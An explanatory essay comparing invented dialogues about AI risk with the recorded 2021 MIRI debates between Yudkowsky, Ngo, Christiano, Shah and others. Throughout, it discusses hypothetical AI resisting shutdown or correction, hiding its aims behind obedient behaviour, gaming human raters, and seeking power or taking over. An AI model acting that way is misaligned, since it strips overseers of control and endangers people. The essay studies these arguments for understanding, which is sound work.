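# Invented skeptics and recorded debates about AI risk: what real opponents showed

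## The dispute, the people and how the 2021 conversations were recorded

Arguments about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity often take the form of a dialogue. In an invented dialogue, one author writes every line, including those of the skeptic, the character who doubts the danger. In *Dialogue (format)*, a wiki page on the web forum LessWrong, Gyrodiot and Ravid describe such a conversation as fictional but its subject as real. In a recorded exchange, real people choose their own words, and somebody publishes the log or transcript. The fullest set of these exchanges on AI risk comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Between November 2021 and February 2022, it published chat logs in which its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued with researchers from other organisations about how hard it will be to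 make powerful AI safe.

Yudkowsky has worked in both forms. His *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which MIRI published in 2018, is an invented dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but no science of orbits. Reaching the Moon stands for building safe AI. Beth works at an institute that studies how to aim rockets. Alfonso, the skeptic, suggests aiming at where the Moon will be when the rocket arrives, and worries that Beth has overlooked something so obvious. She answers that her institute considered the idea very early and that it fails. Alfonso then offers to add steering fins and asks her to prove that no such design could work. Beth asks what path his rocket would follow. "It goes from the Earth to the Moon," he says. When she asks for more detail, he gives variable winds and limited fuel as reasons he can't be more specific.

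In the first MIRI log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), Yudkowsky's opponent is a real person rather than the invented Alfonso. Richard Ngo, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, began the conversation on 5 September 2021 by asking Yudkowsky what kinds of AI he had in mind when he called them hard to make safe. Before answering, Yudkowsky described his "model of the Other Person". People who expect the problem to be easy, he wrote, often have a particular procedure in mind and have missed a basic difficulty that makes one of its steps hard or impossible, so he tends to look for that step. This is a fair description of Alfonso. Three minutes later Ngo replied that he had no such procedure. He was uncertain over a broad range of possibilities and thought the evidence of the past decade pointed towards an easier problem, an answer Alfonso could have given only if Yudkowsky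 had thought of it first.

### What the two sides disagree about

Both exchanges concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In an interview with the AI researcher Daniel Filan, Ngo defined it as AI that performs about as well as humans on a wide range of tasks (transcript in Filan (2022), *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*). Ngo admitted the definition is loose, because nobody yet understands in detail what general intelligence consists of. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, which matters much more when people can no longer overrule the system than when it is weak.

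Yudkowsky thinks misalignment is the likely outcome and that it would probably kill everyone. Rohin Shah, then at the AI company DeepMind, drafted a summary of Yudkowsky's argument in November 2021, and *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022) includes the draft with Yudkowsky's corrections. The argument starts from the expectation that companies will keep improving AI until they reach AGI. Then either someone's AGI destroys the world, or someone uses one to carry out a "pivotal act", Yudkowsky's term for a step that stops everyone else from building an AGI that would destroy it. Both outcomes require plans with enormous effects. The simplest way to produce such plans is to search over possible actions, forecast their results and pick the ones that score highest. Yudkowsky calls this "consequentialism", though it has little to do with the moral theory of that name.

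Yudkowsky further argues that developers select systems for impressive results, which favours good planners but does not determine their goals. Since survival and power help with almost any goal, a capable planner with the wrong goal has reason to seek both at humanity's expense. He also holds that none of the proposed remedies would prevent this. Shah wrote in a draft that catastrophe would follow "unless we find a way to constrain the goals". Yudkowsky did not want to rule out other kinds of solution, so he asked Shah to write that one should expect catastrophe "by default".

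A commenter on *AI views and disagreements AMA*, a forum post that announced a public question session for March 2022, wrote that a misaligned AGI much more powerful than humanity would be a disaster even if it left some people alive. The commenter's reason was that it would control what happens to people much as people now control what happens to chimpanzees.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why its speed matters. If takeoff is gradual, people will see the change coming, they can test systems slightly weaker than humans, and governments will have time to act, although no single group will control the result. If takeoff is sudden, there will be little warning. Researchers would need the theory of alignment ready beforehand, without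 trial and error, and whoever built the first such AI would largely control the outcome. People's views on takeoff speed therefore affect which work they think is worth doing now.

The participants also often use the word "crux", meaning a point that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Fifteen minutes into the first session, Ngo suggested that people might use an early AGI for alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an extremely well-aligned system operating in extremely dangerous territory, and Ngo said that this seemed to be a crux for him.

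### The people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, spoke for the institute and were the most pessimistic of the group. According to MIRI's index to the series, the situation looked "incredibly grim" to Yudkowsky, who saw almost no progress on alignment and had no promising research ideas. Soares largely shared his outlook and spent part of the series restating it in different terms.

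The others worked elsewhere, according to the forum introduction to the series, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind before he moved to OpenAI, where he worked on governance and forecasting. He told Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up to AGI, though it might be too short for governments to respond unless they had already prepared. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit he had recently founded. He was the main defender of gradual takeoff, but according to Astral Codex Ten he put the chance of a fast one at about a third.

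Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where Karnofsky was co-chief executive. In a 2020 report, Cotra used estimates of the computation used by brains and by evolution to forecast when AGI would arrive, and Karnofsky defended the report against Yudkowsky in writing. Ngo told Filan that he largely deferred to it on timing, and recalled its median date as about 2045 or 2050. Yudkowsky's opponents drew on one another's work, so their agreement on a date should not count as several independent opinions.

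Shah worked at DeepMind and edited the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field. He said he was in "violent agreement" with Yudkowsky that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that companies will eventually build systems that do it. According to Shah and Yudkowsky, he was relatively optimistic because he thought partial safety measures might hold up to the level of ability that a pivotal act requires, and that an AI might acquire good enough goals without much special effort. He also expected developers to coordinate on avoiding some of the worst risks. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, joined for parts of the series.

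### How the conversations ran

MIRI created several channels for the discussion on Discord, a group-chat service. In the opening debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky typed to each other in real time while Soares moderated and spectators read along. Sessions lasted 90 minutes by default. On 5 September they started at 11:00 by the log's clock, stopped at 12:30 and invited the spectators to comment during the break. They resumed about half an hour later and finished after 14:30, by which time it was 23:30 for Ngo. Soares had little to do, and towards the end he remarked that Ngo and Yudkowsky were "doing all my jobs for me". He warned them when the break was near and said what he thought was the crux, but asked them not to get sidetracked by answering him.

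Between sessions, Ngo wrote a running summary of both sides in shared documents, and others added comments in the margin. His first version said Yudkowsky claimed that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky objected that this amounted to giving up, and said he meant that they were not on course to be good enough. Ngo tried a second wording, Yudkowsky raised the same objection, and Ngo added "on our current trajectory", which Yudkowsky accepted. The exchange took two days, and the published log includes all of it. Without this exchange, a reader could easily mistake Yudkowsky's conditional forecast for an unconditional one.

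Colours in the published text distinguish live chat from document text and marginal comments, and in the last log from emails too. Messages show when they were sent, and later additions have a date and a label. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited and posted the series with formatting help from Matthew Graves, according to its contents page, *2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to an introductory note to the first log, MIRI corrected typos and a handful of confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks, figures and links, and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but otherwise cut nothing of substance. It also reordered some messages to make the conversation flow better and marked these with extra timestamps, so a reply directly under a question may have followed something else in the original channel.

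There are twelve logs. MIRI's index gives their order and the dates of the conversations, all in 2021.

| Log | Conversation | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty | 5–12 September | Whether powerful AI can avoid consequentialism |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains | 14 September | Whether that concept helps to predict anything |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds" | 14–15 September | Gradual or sudden takeoff |
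| Soares, Tallinn, and Yudkowsky discuss AGI cognition | 18–20 September | Comments on the Ngo debate |
| Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 20–21 September | Takeoff, continued |
| Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 21–22 September | Trend lines and economic effects |
| More Christiano, Cotra, and Yudkowsky on AI progress | 22–24 September | Early prototypes and concrete predictions |
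| Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism | 23 September – 2 October | Group discussion of forecasting methods |
| Ngo's view on alignment difficulty | 25 September | Ngo's own case, with replies |
| Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts | 4 October | What a pivotal act demands of an AI |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI predictions and human intelligence | 19 October – 27 November | Near-term forecasts and human evolution |
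| Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures | 6–14 November | Why alignment may generalise less well than ability |

Between the fifth and sixth logs, the index also lists Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an invented dialogue in which he attacks Cotra's forecasting method. The next entry is Karnofsky's reply of 23 December.

Publication began on 15 November 2021, and MIRI (2021) posted the third log a week later. Christiano and Yudkowsky were still talking then, so the end of their exchange overlapped with public comment on the first logs. Eight logs were out by MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021), and MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the remaining four and a question session with the participants. In that session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: AMA / Discussion*, one reader put the total length of the series at 198,846 words and asked whether anyone planned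 to summarise it.

### Yudkowsky's notes to the reader

Yudkowsky had already expected problems with summaries. On 6 November, before MIRI published anything, he wrote two notes that now appear at the top of the first log. One is about his own conduct in the debate. He had arrived with guesses about the main sticking point, while Ngo had arrived with questions. On rereading, he thought he looked evasive, "like I'm weirdly not just directly answering Richard's questions". He believed many of the answers came later, and suggested it would have looked better if both men had stated their positions first. Ngo had reached a similar view on his own. By 25 September he had spent much of the debate "poking Eliezer about his views", as he put it, so he wrote out his positive case in the document that became *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*.

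Yudkowsky called the mismatch minor. A commenter in the closing discussion saw a more general habit. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky matches what people say to a familiar pattern and then answers the thinking he associates with that pattern, which is only sometimes what the person actually thinks. The opening exchange with Ngo fits that description, although Yudkowsky said there that he would try to answer Ngo's question first. Even in a recorded exchange with a real opponent, a speaker may spend some of the time answering views the opponent doesn't hold.

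In the other note, Yudkowsky asks readers not to call any idea or argument of his the "main" or "primary" one. He explained that people come to him with different sticking points, and he says different things to each of them. In earlier years he had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, but people close to Open Philanthropy now got stuck on other points. He suggested replacement phrases, such as "Eliezer replied that" for "Eliezer's main reply is", because readers can observe what he replied but would be guessing at his state of mind if they called it his main reply.

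Yudkowsky made the same request by email that day, after Shah's draft summary referred to his "main argument". Shah agreed to change the wording but said that something would be lost, because readers would want to know whether this was one of several independent reasons for pessimism, whose removal would hardly matter, or the central one, whose refutation would change Yudkowsky's overall view. Shah also asked him what the main argument was, if there was one. The version that Shah (2022) published in January uses the phrase "his argument in this dialogue".

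Yudkowsky's rule is sound for quoting him, and it means that an argument's absence from the Ngo log does not show that he lacked it. Shah's complaint is also sound. The debaters were looking for cruxes, and it is hard to find someone's crux if they won't say which of their arguments their view depends on.

### What the logs preserve and what they leave out

Besides rejecting the role of the Other Person, Ngo objected later in the first session that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", since it assumes that the world ends unless somebody takes drastic action. He agreed to argue within it for the time being, so much of the rest of the debate depends on a premise he had accepted only provisionally.

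Ngo could also ask follow-up questions, and in one exchange this led Yudkowsky to replace a figure of speech with a fairly definite claim. When Yudkowsky spoke of "cranking up" an AGI until it became dangerous, Ngo asked whether he meant more computation on the same data. Yudkowsky said he meant running it for more steps on more processors. When Ngo asked what kind of training he was assuming, Yudkowsky stopped, saying he was reluctant to speculate in print about clever routes to AGI.

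Some explanations visibly failed. On 8 September Ngo offered to drop his skepticism temporarily and try to learn what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism. Yudkowsky compared the insight to a child's discovery that numbers add up to the same total in any order. He thought people would need homework exercises to acquire it, but he did not know which exercises to set. Alfonso often fails to understand Beth too, but their author decided in advance that the fault is Alfonso's. In Ngo's case, readers have to judge whether the idea is deep and hard to teach or too vague to use, and the log alone is compatible with either.

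The claims are also dated and attributed to real people. On 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky said he mostly expected less than five years to pass between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that could destroy the world if somebody turned it up. He added that it would not surprise him if the world ended before ordinary buyers could get self-driving cars. Readers can check Ngo's forecasts in the same way. An invented dialogue also has a publication date, and readers can hold its author to what it asserts, but its skeptic is not a real person who can later turn out to be right or wrong.

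The logs have several weaknesses as evidence. MIRI was a party to the dispute, and it also hosted the debate, supplied the moderator and edited the text. The speakers knew that strangers would read them, and Yudkowsky once proposed keeping to a single topic "for publishability reasons". The logs are a complete record of the channels, but some relevant material was never posted there. Ngo and Yudkowsky referred to earlier emails and to unpublished work with Cotra, and Yudkowsky said that the pivotal act he had in mind was different from the one he was using as an example. Later conversations may also have had different editing rules. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a follow-up chat, opens with Scott Alexander assuming that both men may edit the log before its release. A real log can also contain invented testimony. One reader of the Shah and Yudkowsky log complained that Yudkowsky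 had made his case for expecting catastrophe partly in the voice of someone who had lived through it.

The choice of participants is the most serious limitation. MIRI described them as researchers on existential risk from AI, and the forum introduction called them effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and counts AI among its main concerns. Ngo began the first session by agreeing that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looked very difficult. The participants already accepted much of the case for AI risk and disputed the odds, the timing or the remedies. The conversations did not include anyone to represent people who doubt that AGI is coming or that it would have goals.

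## How an author controls an invented skeptic

An invented dialogue can include someone who doubts the whole case for AI risk, but its author decides which objections the skeptic raises, in what order and how well. The author also decides whether a follow-up question gets an answer, what the skeptic concedes and whose view the story proves right. Yudkowsky has had a lot of practice at this. The wiki page by Gyrodiot and Ravid lists seventeen dialogues that he posted between April 2008 and November 2025, when *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* appeared.

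### A skeptic who asks for explanations

In the rocket dialogue that MIRI published in 2018, Alfonso mostly asks Beth to explain herself. Her institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, which is an orbit, and how to add up ever smaller vectors, which is the beginning of calculus. Alfonso asks what either has to do with reaching the Moon. Cannons remind him of Jules Verne, and he objects that the designers of modern aircraft have given up on them. Beth answers three times, in nearly the same words, that he is drawing too direct a line from today's mathematics to tomorrow's rockets. His questions let her describe MIRI's research one piece at a time, and a newcomer might well ask the same things.

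Two of Alfonso's follow-up questions go unanswered. Beth mentions that a rocket's path may become easier to predict once it is high enough. Alfonso asks why, and she suggests leaving that aside. Later she worries that steering fins may stop working at great heights. He asks why they would, and she says they can go into that too, but moves on to something else. Readers can answer both questions because they know that the air runs out. The corresponding question about AI is why methods that control today's systems should fail on much more capable ones. Readers don't know the answer to that, and it is one of the main things people dispute, but Alfonso drops it as soon as Beth does. When Yudkowsky declined to answer one of Ngo's questions in 2021, he had to say so and give a reason.

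Alfonso also never asks why engineers can't launch a few rockets, watch them miss and correct the design. Several readers noticed this gap, and one wrote extra lines in which Alfonso points out that early aeroplanes crashed often, and Beth has to reply that the first rocket to miss the Moon will destroy the Earth. Another reader defended the omission, saying that Yudkowsky meant the comparison to describe a kind of research and left the urgency of that research to other essays. That is a fair defence of the dialogue as an explanation, but as an argument the dialogue still relies heavily on the reader's knowledge of physics. Readers know Alfonso is wrong to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth, so they are unlikely to consider whether he might be right about rockets.

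Beth says that a plan with many plausible elements, which nobody has managed to refute, still has roughly no chance of reaching the Moon. Alfonso calls this "a bit paranoid". Beth restates her claim at greater length, and the dialogue ends without a reply from Alfonso.

### Trapaucius's case for obedience

Yudkowsky's *On Fleshling Safety: A Debate by Klurl and Trapaucius*, posted in October 2025, runs to about 23,000 words. He asks readers to treat it as nonfiction in a fictional frame. The speakers are machines who build space stations, and their names echo those of the two inventors in Stanisław Lem's *Cyberiad*. Long ago, Trapaucius released a simple self-copying chemical on a lifeless planet. When he last looked, 20,000 years before the story opens, it had evolved into humans, who made hand axes and bows. Klurl fears that humans have become dangerous, Trapaucius sees no danger, and the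 two argue about it on the way to see them. Humans stand for AI in this story, and Trapaucius is the skeptic.

Klurl and Trapaucius first argue about what the creatures can do. Trapaucius says the creatures could not have built nuclear weapons, since they are too weak to turn a centrifuge, die before they can learn all the necessary skills and cannot multiply large numbers in their heads. Each time, Klurl answers that Trapaucius has thought of an obstacle without asking how a clever creature would get round it. Trapaucius then raises his best fact, that the creatures' brains run at a ten-millionth of machine speed. Klurl has to stop and think, and complains that he should have heard this earlier. He then works out that the creatures would still have had time for about 60 trillion mental steps in sequence, which he considers enough. The skeptic makes a good point here, but Yudkowsky chose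 when he would make it and had the answer ready.

Their longer argument is about motives. Machines have "korrigibility", a built-in willingness to accept correction from whoever made them. The word plays on "corrigibility", the AI safety term for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Trapaucius expects the creatures to have it too. He says obeying one's maker is the simplest way for a mind to work, because it needs to keep track of only one purpose instead of two. He also argues that natural selection would favour obedience, since children who ignore their parents walk off cliffs. He has seen young creatures learning from their parents, and he blames their disobedience on the same sloppiness that causes their mistakes in arithmetic. Because he started life on the planet, he reasons that he is everyone's ultimate parent, so the creatures will obey him too and let him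 change what they want.

Klurl agrees that children often listen to their parents but denies that this shows korrigibility. Some mixture of love, imitation and respect could make them listen at home but behave quite differently when a strange ship arrives and demands iridium. Korrigibility seems simple to Trapaucius because machines have a single word for it, but that word stands for many kilobytes of code in the machines' own minds.

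He also warns against starting from a desired result and then looking for reasons evolution would produce it. One example is expecting natural selection to make foxes eat fewer rabbits because they will starve if they eat too many. Mathematical work showed that the benefit to the group would have to be enormous to outweigh even a small advantage to the greedy individual. When experimenters selected whole populations for slow growth, some individuals ate the young of others.

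Klurl puts the disagreement into numbers. Suppose that korrigibility is *r* times as likely as each of *n* rival sets of motives that would also keep a child alive. Its probability is then *r*/(*r* + *n*). If it is ten times as likely as each of a thousand rivals, its probability is 10/1,010, or about 1%. If it is a trillion times as likely as each of ten rivals, it is almost certain. So Trapaucius needs to show that evolution favours obedience strongly enough to outweigh the number of alternatives.

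A capable skeptic would ask where the thousand rivals come from. Trapaucius looks worried for a moment, then says that it doesn't matter, because the creatures have culture and culture might make them korrigible. He admits that he has no argument for this yet but expects to think of one. He never asks Klurl to justify the quantities, though even a reader who admired Klurl's way of stating the disagreement wanted some justification for them.

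Yudkowsky also makes Trapaucius greedy. The share of the creatures' precious metals that he expects as tribute rises in steps from half to all of it, and he ends up expecting to become their eternal dictator. Klurl twice suggests that drink is affecting Trapaucius. Yet some of Trapaucius's objections deserve a more credible speaker. He complains that Klurl's theory of some other, unspecified motive can never be proved wrong, and critics of Yudkowsky make the same complaint in earnest. He also asks why Klurl's warnings about wishful thinking don't apply equally to Klurl. Klurl replies that most possible minds are not korrigible, so anyone who expects korrigibility has more to explain.

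### How the story settles the argument

When the ship arrives, the creatures have thousands of nuclear missiles. Trapaucius calls this a minor point because the missiles can't take the ship by surprise. He has found religious writings in which people promise their Creator whatever he asks, and he declares that he has won.

To gather more evidence, the machines seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and order her to give true and false answers to sums so that they can build a lie detector. She tenses her muscles whenever they tell her to lie, hoping they will learn to look for the tension. Trapaucius then asks whether people would accept him more readily if he left his ship unprotected. She says no, and he takes this as proof of good faith. At her suggestion, he leaves his knowledge behind for people to study and plans to come back.

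Readers can see her thoughts, so they know he is wrong about her. At the end of the story, people spurred on by the visit build an AI. When it is about to become superintelligent, a device inside a mountain explodes and destroys all life on Earth. Trapaucius had unknowingly buried the device there billions of years earlier, driven by hidden circuitry that exists in every machine's mind to prevent any rival superintelligence. When he returns for his metals, he finds ash and is annoyed most that nobody can now settle the argument.

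The two machines therefore never learn who was right about obedience. Readers do, because the creatures are human like them, and they know that people love their parents but would not all hand their minds over to a robot. But the narrator also says that Klurl's caution was unnecessary from the start, since the creatures would never have harmed anyone the machines considered important. One reader pointed out that Trapaucius was therefore right that the galaxy was a safe place and that some sort of filter would keep it so. Another reader doubted that Trapaucius was entirely wrong even about obedience, since some real people would probably give a robot creator a little iridium and volunteer for modest changes to their values.

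### Whether the contest was fair

Veedrac, a commenter on LessWrong, called Yudkowsky's dialogue a misuse of the format and wrote a parody. One character fears that a random-number generator will next produce 8,888,888,888, and the other gives increasingly silly reasons why it won't. When the number comes up, the second character asks how the first knew, and he replies that he had already refuted the arguments against it. Veedrac objected that bad arguments against an outcome don't make it likely, but an author can make it happen anyway. A character in a story might pray and then win the lottery. Prayer and lottery wins both exist, but the author made up the connection. Since Yudkowsky had offered the dialogue as nonfiction, Veedrac accused him of "cheating evidence into play".

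Another commenter replied that Klurl mostly tells Trapaucius not to be so sure. When Trapaucius remarks that Klurl never predicted what they would find, Klurl agrees and says he only argued against ruling it out. The commenter admitted that Klurl's examples match humanity improbably well, which makes the story less believable. But the commenter argued that readers can easily follow examples they already know, and can't object that such examples might be impossible, so they can see clearly that Trapaucius's conclusion does not follow from his reasons.

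This defence works well for the argument about nuclear weapons, where Klurl only asks Trapaucius to keep a possibility open. It works less well for the argument about motives, where Klurl says that even with selection pushing towards it, "korrigibility still ends up unlikely". That is a claim about odds, and a single planet chosen by the author can't establish it. The defender also accepted that a story's fairness depends on how well its outcome represents reality, which is what the two sides disagree about in the case of AI.

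Another reader objected that Yudkowsky had left out the view of people who trust a current model such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think Anthropic's training succeeded in teaching the model to follow instructions because the text it learned from already contained that idea. They do not think obedience comes naturally to every mind. They expect the training to hold up well enough in new situations, even if nobody can predict the model's response to every phrasing. Newton's theory of gravity is also only approximately right, and it was good enough for landing on the Moon. The reader allowed that this view might be deluded, but said the dialogue did a poor job of explaining why.

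In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Trapaucius never argues from what training has achieved, and the set-up gives him little chance to. He dropped a chemical into an ocean and left, whereas Anthropic chooses what its models learn from, tests them and trains them again. He comes closest when he says that machine children also emerge from a vast range of possible minds and still end up korrigible. Klurl answers that, by the same reasoning, foxes would spare rabbits. Klurl later adds that nobody has done the careful work on the creatures that a machine parent does on its own child. It therefore matters a great deal whether training an AI is more like a machine parent's design or more like natural selection, but Yudkowsky has no character argue that it is more like design.

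Yudkowsky said in the comments that he was answering effective altruists who reply that training gives an AI a reason to want the right things. They add that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, does not pick a network at random. Trapaucius repeatedly says much the same about evolution. Trapaucius therefore represents an argument that Yudkowsky had met, though the reader who mentioned Claude had described a stronger one.

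### Why Yudkowsky writes fiction

In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan asked Yudkowsky why he writes fiction. Yudkowsky answered that "nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience". He can use diagrams to explain a proof of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. To make somebody feel what it is like to reason that way, he has to write a character who does it. *On Fleshling Safety* certainly conveys the experience of being Klurl, who must argue with someone who hears every objection without changing position. But the story offers little knowledge about how many rival sets of motives there are.

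In the same interview he told Horgan to be careful with vivid stories. Each added detail makes a prediction less probable but can make it sound more plausible. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group of experts estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union would also break down. Their estimate was higher than a second group's estimate for the breakdown alone.

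Horgan had also dismissed the Singularity, the idea of a sudden leap to superhuman intelligence, as an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing people, because some people will be escapist whatever the truth is. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's own portrait of Trapaucius, because greed and drink may explain why a skeptic reasons badly but are not evidence about the creatures.

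### An optimist with better lines

Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, has shown that an invented skeptic need not be a fool. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023), a pessimist called Doomimir argues with an optimist called Simplicia, and both names are unflattering. Simplicia brings a conversation in which GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, agrees to let a user shut it down and adjust its goals. Doomimir says GPT-4 is only playing a role. When she shows that it can also explain why an AI bent on making paperclips would resist shutdown, he suspects it read about this in training, but she has already replaced the paperclips with a nonsense word and got much the same answer. Trapaucius also ran experiments, but he admits he never thought to study the creatures' motives.

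She also has a reply to the kind of argument Klurl would later make. Researchers trained a small network on 80% of the possible sums in clock arithmetic on a 59-hour dial, and it got the remaining sums right. A vast number of other rules fit the same training examples, so someone who hadn't run the experiment might have put the chance of the network learning the right one at almost nothing. In Klurl's terms, *n* was huge and *r* was larger still. The result shows that counting alternatives settles little until somebody has measured how strongly training favours the right one, though it doesn't show that a network can learn good conduct as reliably as arithmetic.

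Doomimir also compares a language model to a captured alien whom a director forces to act in a play. Even if she learns the part of an obedient character perfectly, the director won't know whether she plans to rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before her capture, while a network starts with none and learns from human writing.

She also concedes that an AI might satisfy its drives in ways that people would find horrible, and that a superintelligence would probably end up with consistent goals that override its obedience. When Doomimir asks why this doesn't ruin her optimism, she says she is claiming only that disaster isn't certain. That claim is easy to defend, as is Klurl's position when he asks only that Trapaucius not rule something out. An author can help a character a great deal by giving the other one more to prove. At the end, both tell the audience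 that the future depends on the AI community working out which of them is right, and Doomimir adds, "We're hosed."

Davis gave Simplicia many more follow-up questions in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Still unhappy with the comparison to an alien actress, she asks Doomimir what it predicts about how models behave. He says that a con man may repay five dollars to borrow more later, so a safe test may not exist. She then raises a video-game AI that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this. Doomimir makes a strong reply by asking whether she could have named that failure in advance.

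Simplicia asks what the actress analogy was for if Doomimir is making no claims about existing models. Her question prompts him to say more carefully that good outward behaviour doesn't reveal what a system is aiming at, even if no present model is plotting anything. Ngo's questions sometimes had the same effect on Yudkowsky, but here one person wrote both the question and the answer.

Davis also controls the debate through what he keeps Doomimir from saying. Doomimir argues that human raters make mistakes, so training will favour an AI that learns to please the raters over one that does what they intended. Simplicia replies that networks can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty unreliable labels for every correct one. She says this works only while the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Raters who all make the same mistake would break that condition, but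 Doomimir doesn't point this out. A little later, she asks whether he has empirical evidence that training won't work for goodness. He says he does, but the doorbell rings and the curtain falls before he can present it.

These dialogues show that much of what is wrong with Trapaucius comes from Yudkowsky's choices rather than the dialogue form. Some of the difficulty remains even when the author is generous to the skeptic, as the comments on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* show. One reader thought Simplicia had conceded too much, since a language model could become more intelligent without gaining any goals. Another wrote a rival dialogue with an optimist called Simon Strawman, who has to accept that asking a model about shutdown is different from shutting it down. A third reader found Simon's position too weak and proposed a better test, in which ChatGPT is given what looks like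 a working shutdown command and told to shut itself down, to see whether it does.

One reader wished Davis had made Doomimir answer an objection to the idea that language models are nice only because of hidden motives, "because I don't know what he'd say". Someone replied that very few pessimists believe current models have such motives, which drew the complaint that pessimists should then stop comparing these models to captive aliens.

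## Richard Ngo's questions about why alignment should be hard

Ngo had a real pessimist to question, unlike the reader who wanted an answer from Doomimir. He rejected the role of the Other Person, who believes in some particular easy fix, and spent most of three sessions, on 5, 8 and 14 September 2021, asking why an AI capable enough to be useful should also be dangerous.

### A mathematician with no goals in the world

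In the opening session of his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo distinguished between solving intellectual problems and achieving outcomes in the world. He thought a system that had mostly learned to make predictions would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. People might therefore build AIs that understood the world far better than humans do but were much less "agentic". By agency he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods.

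Ngo's test case was a mathematical program that learns to prove theorems set by another program. He expected that it could become far better than any human at proving theorems without having goals about anything outside mathematics. He counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as some evidence for this, since it could do a range of reasoning tasks and showed little agency.

Ngo also gave two reasons why humans are a poor guide to AI. People can't inherit what their parents learned, so each generation has to learn it again, which rewards a very general ability to learn. Our ancestors also spent their days surviving rather than doing mathematics. Yudkowsky agreed with both points. Ngo then argued that, because evolution did very little to fit brains for science, an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly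 agreed, but said Ngo would keep overestimating the gap until he knew what the two abilities have in common.

Yudkowsky illustrated this with cars. It is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Its makers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to lack the ability just because it has never seen one, since whatever it learned about driving works for any colour. He believed that "deep problem-solving patterns" connect theorem-proving with other kinds of thought in the same way. People prove theorems by reusing abilities that evolved for chipping stone axes and dealing with other people. An AI that learned mathematics in a similarly general way might be close to having those other abilities too.

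The analogy makes Yudkowsky's claim easy to understand but gives little reason to believe it. Everyone already knows what driving a red car has in common with driving a blue one, but Ngo was asking whether proving a theorem and manipulating a person are nearly that similar. He suggested that they examine the common element in detail, and Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone.

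Yudkowsky argued, without relying on the details, that people who don't know how two abilities work will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo replied that ignorance can also make people lump abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more inclined to assume that anything able to see could also hear. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that Ngo was separating abilities too much rather than lumping them together.

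Shortly before the first break, Yudkowsky conceded that it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic. Human mathematicians certainly pursue goals, he said, because they prove small results on the way to big ones. But an AI might combine a vast memory for patterns with a fairly simple search, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero does, and the search might not need to reflect on itself. He said he might be wrong, but nothing in his model of intelligence ruled out such a system.

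Yudkowsky had earlier allowed that a shallow system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Ngo had in mind an AI that understands mathematics more deeply than people do, and perhaps little else. Yudkowsky never plainly granted that such an AI was possible.

### What a safe system would be for

Yudkowsky's concession was limited because he knew of no proof that would save the world. If somebody could save it by printing one out, he would switch his research to theorem-provers at once. In the best case, he thought, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years before too many others could build one that killed everybody. Somebody had to use that time to prevent this, through what he called a pivotal act. If people could do it without advanced AI, they could do it today, and he saw no way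 to.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them only to melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. He used it to show how much power such an act would take and did not propose doing it.

Ngo's candidate was alignment research, with proofs as a simpler case to start from. Yudkowsky thought the two were very different, and asked Ngo to predict why Yudkowsky considered science more dangerous than mathematics. Ngo guessed that humans have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. Yudkowsky accepted that as one reason and added two more. An AI scientist has to model the real world to make up hypotheses about it. Science also usually involves designing experiments, a form of planning that requires searching for a setup whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true.

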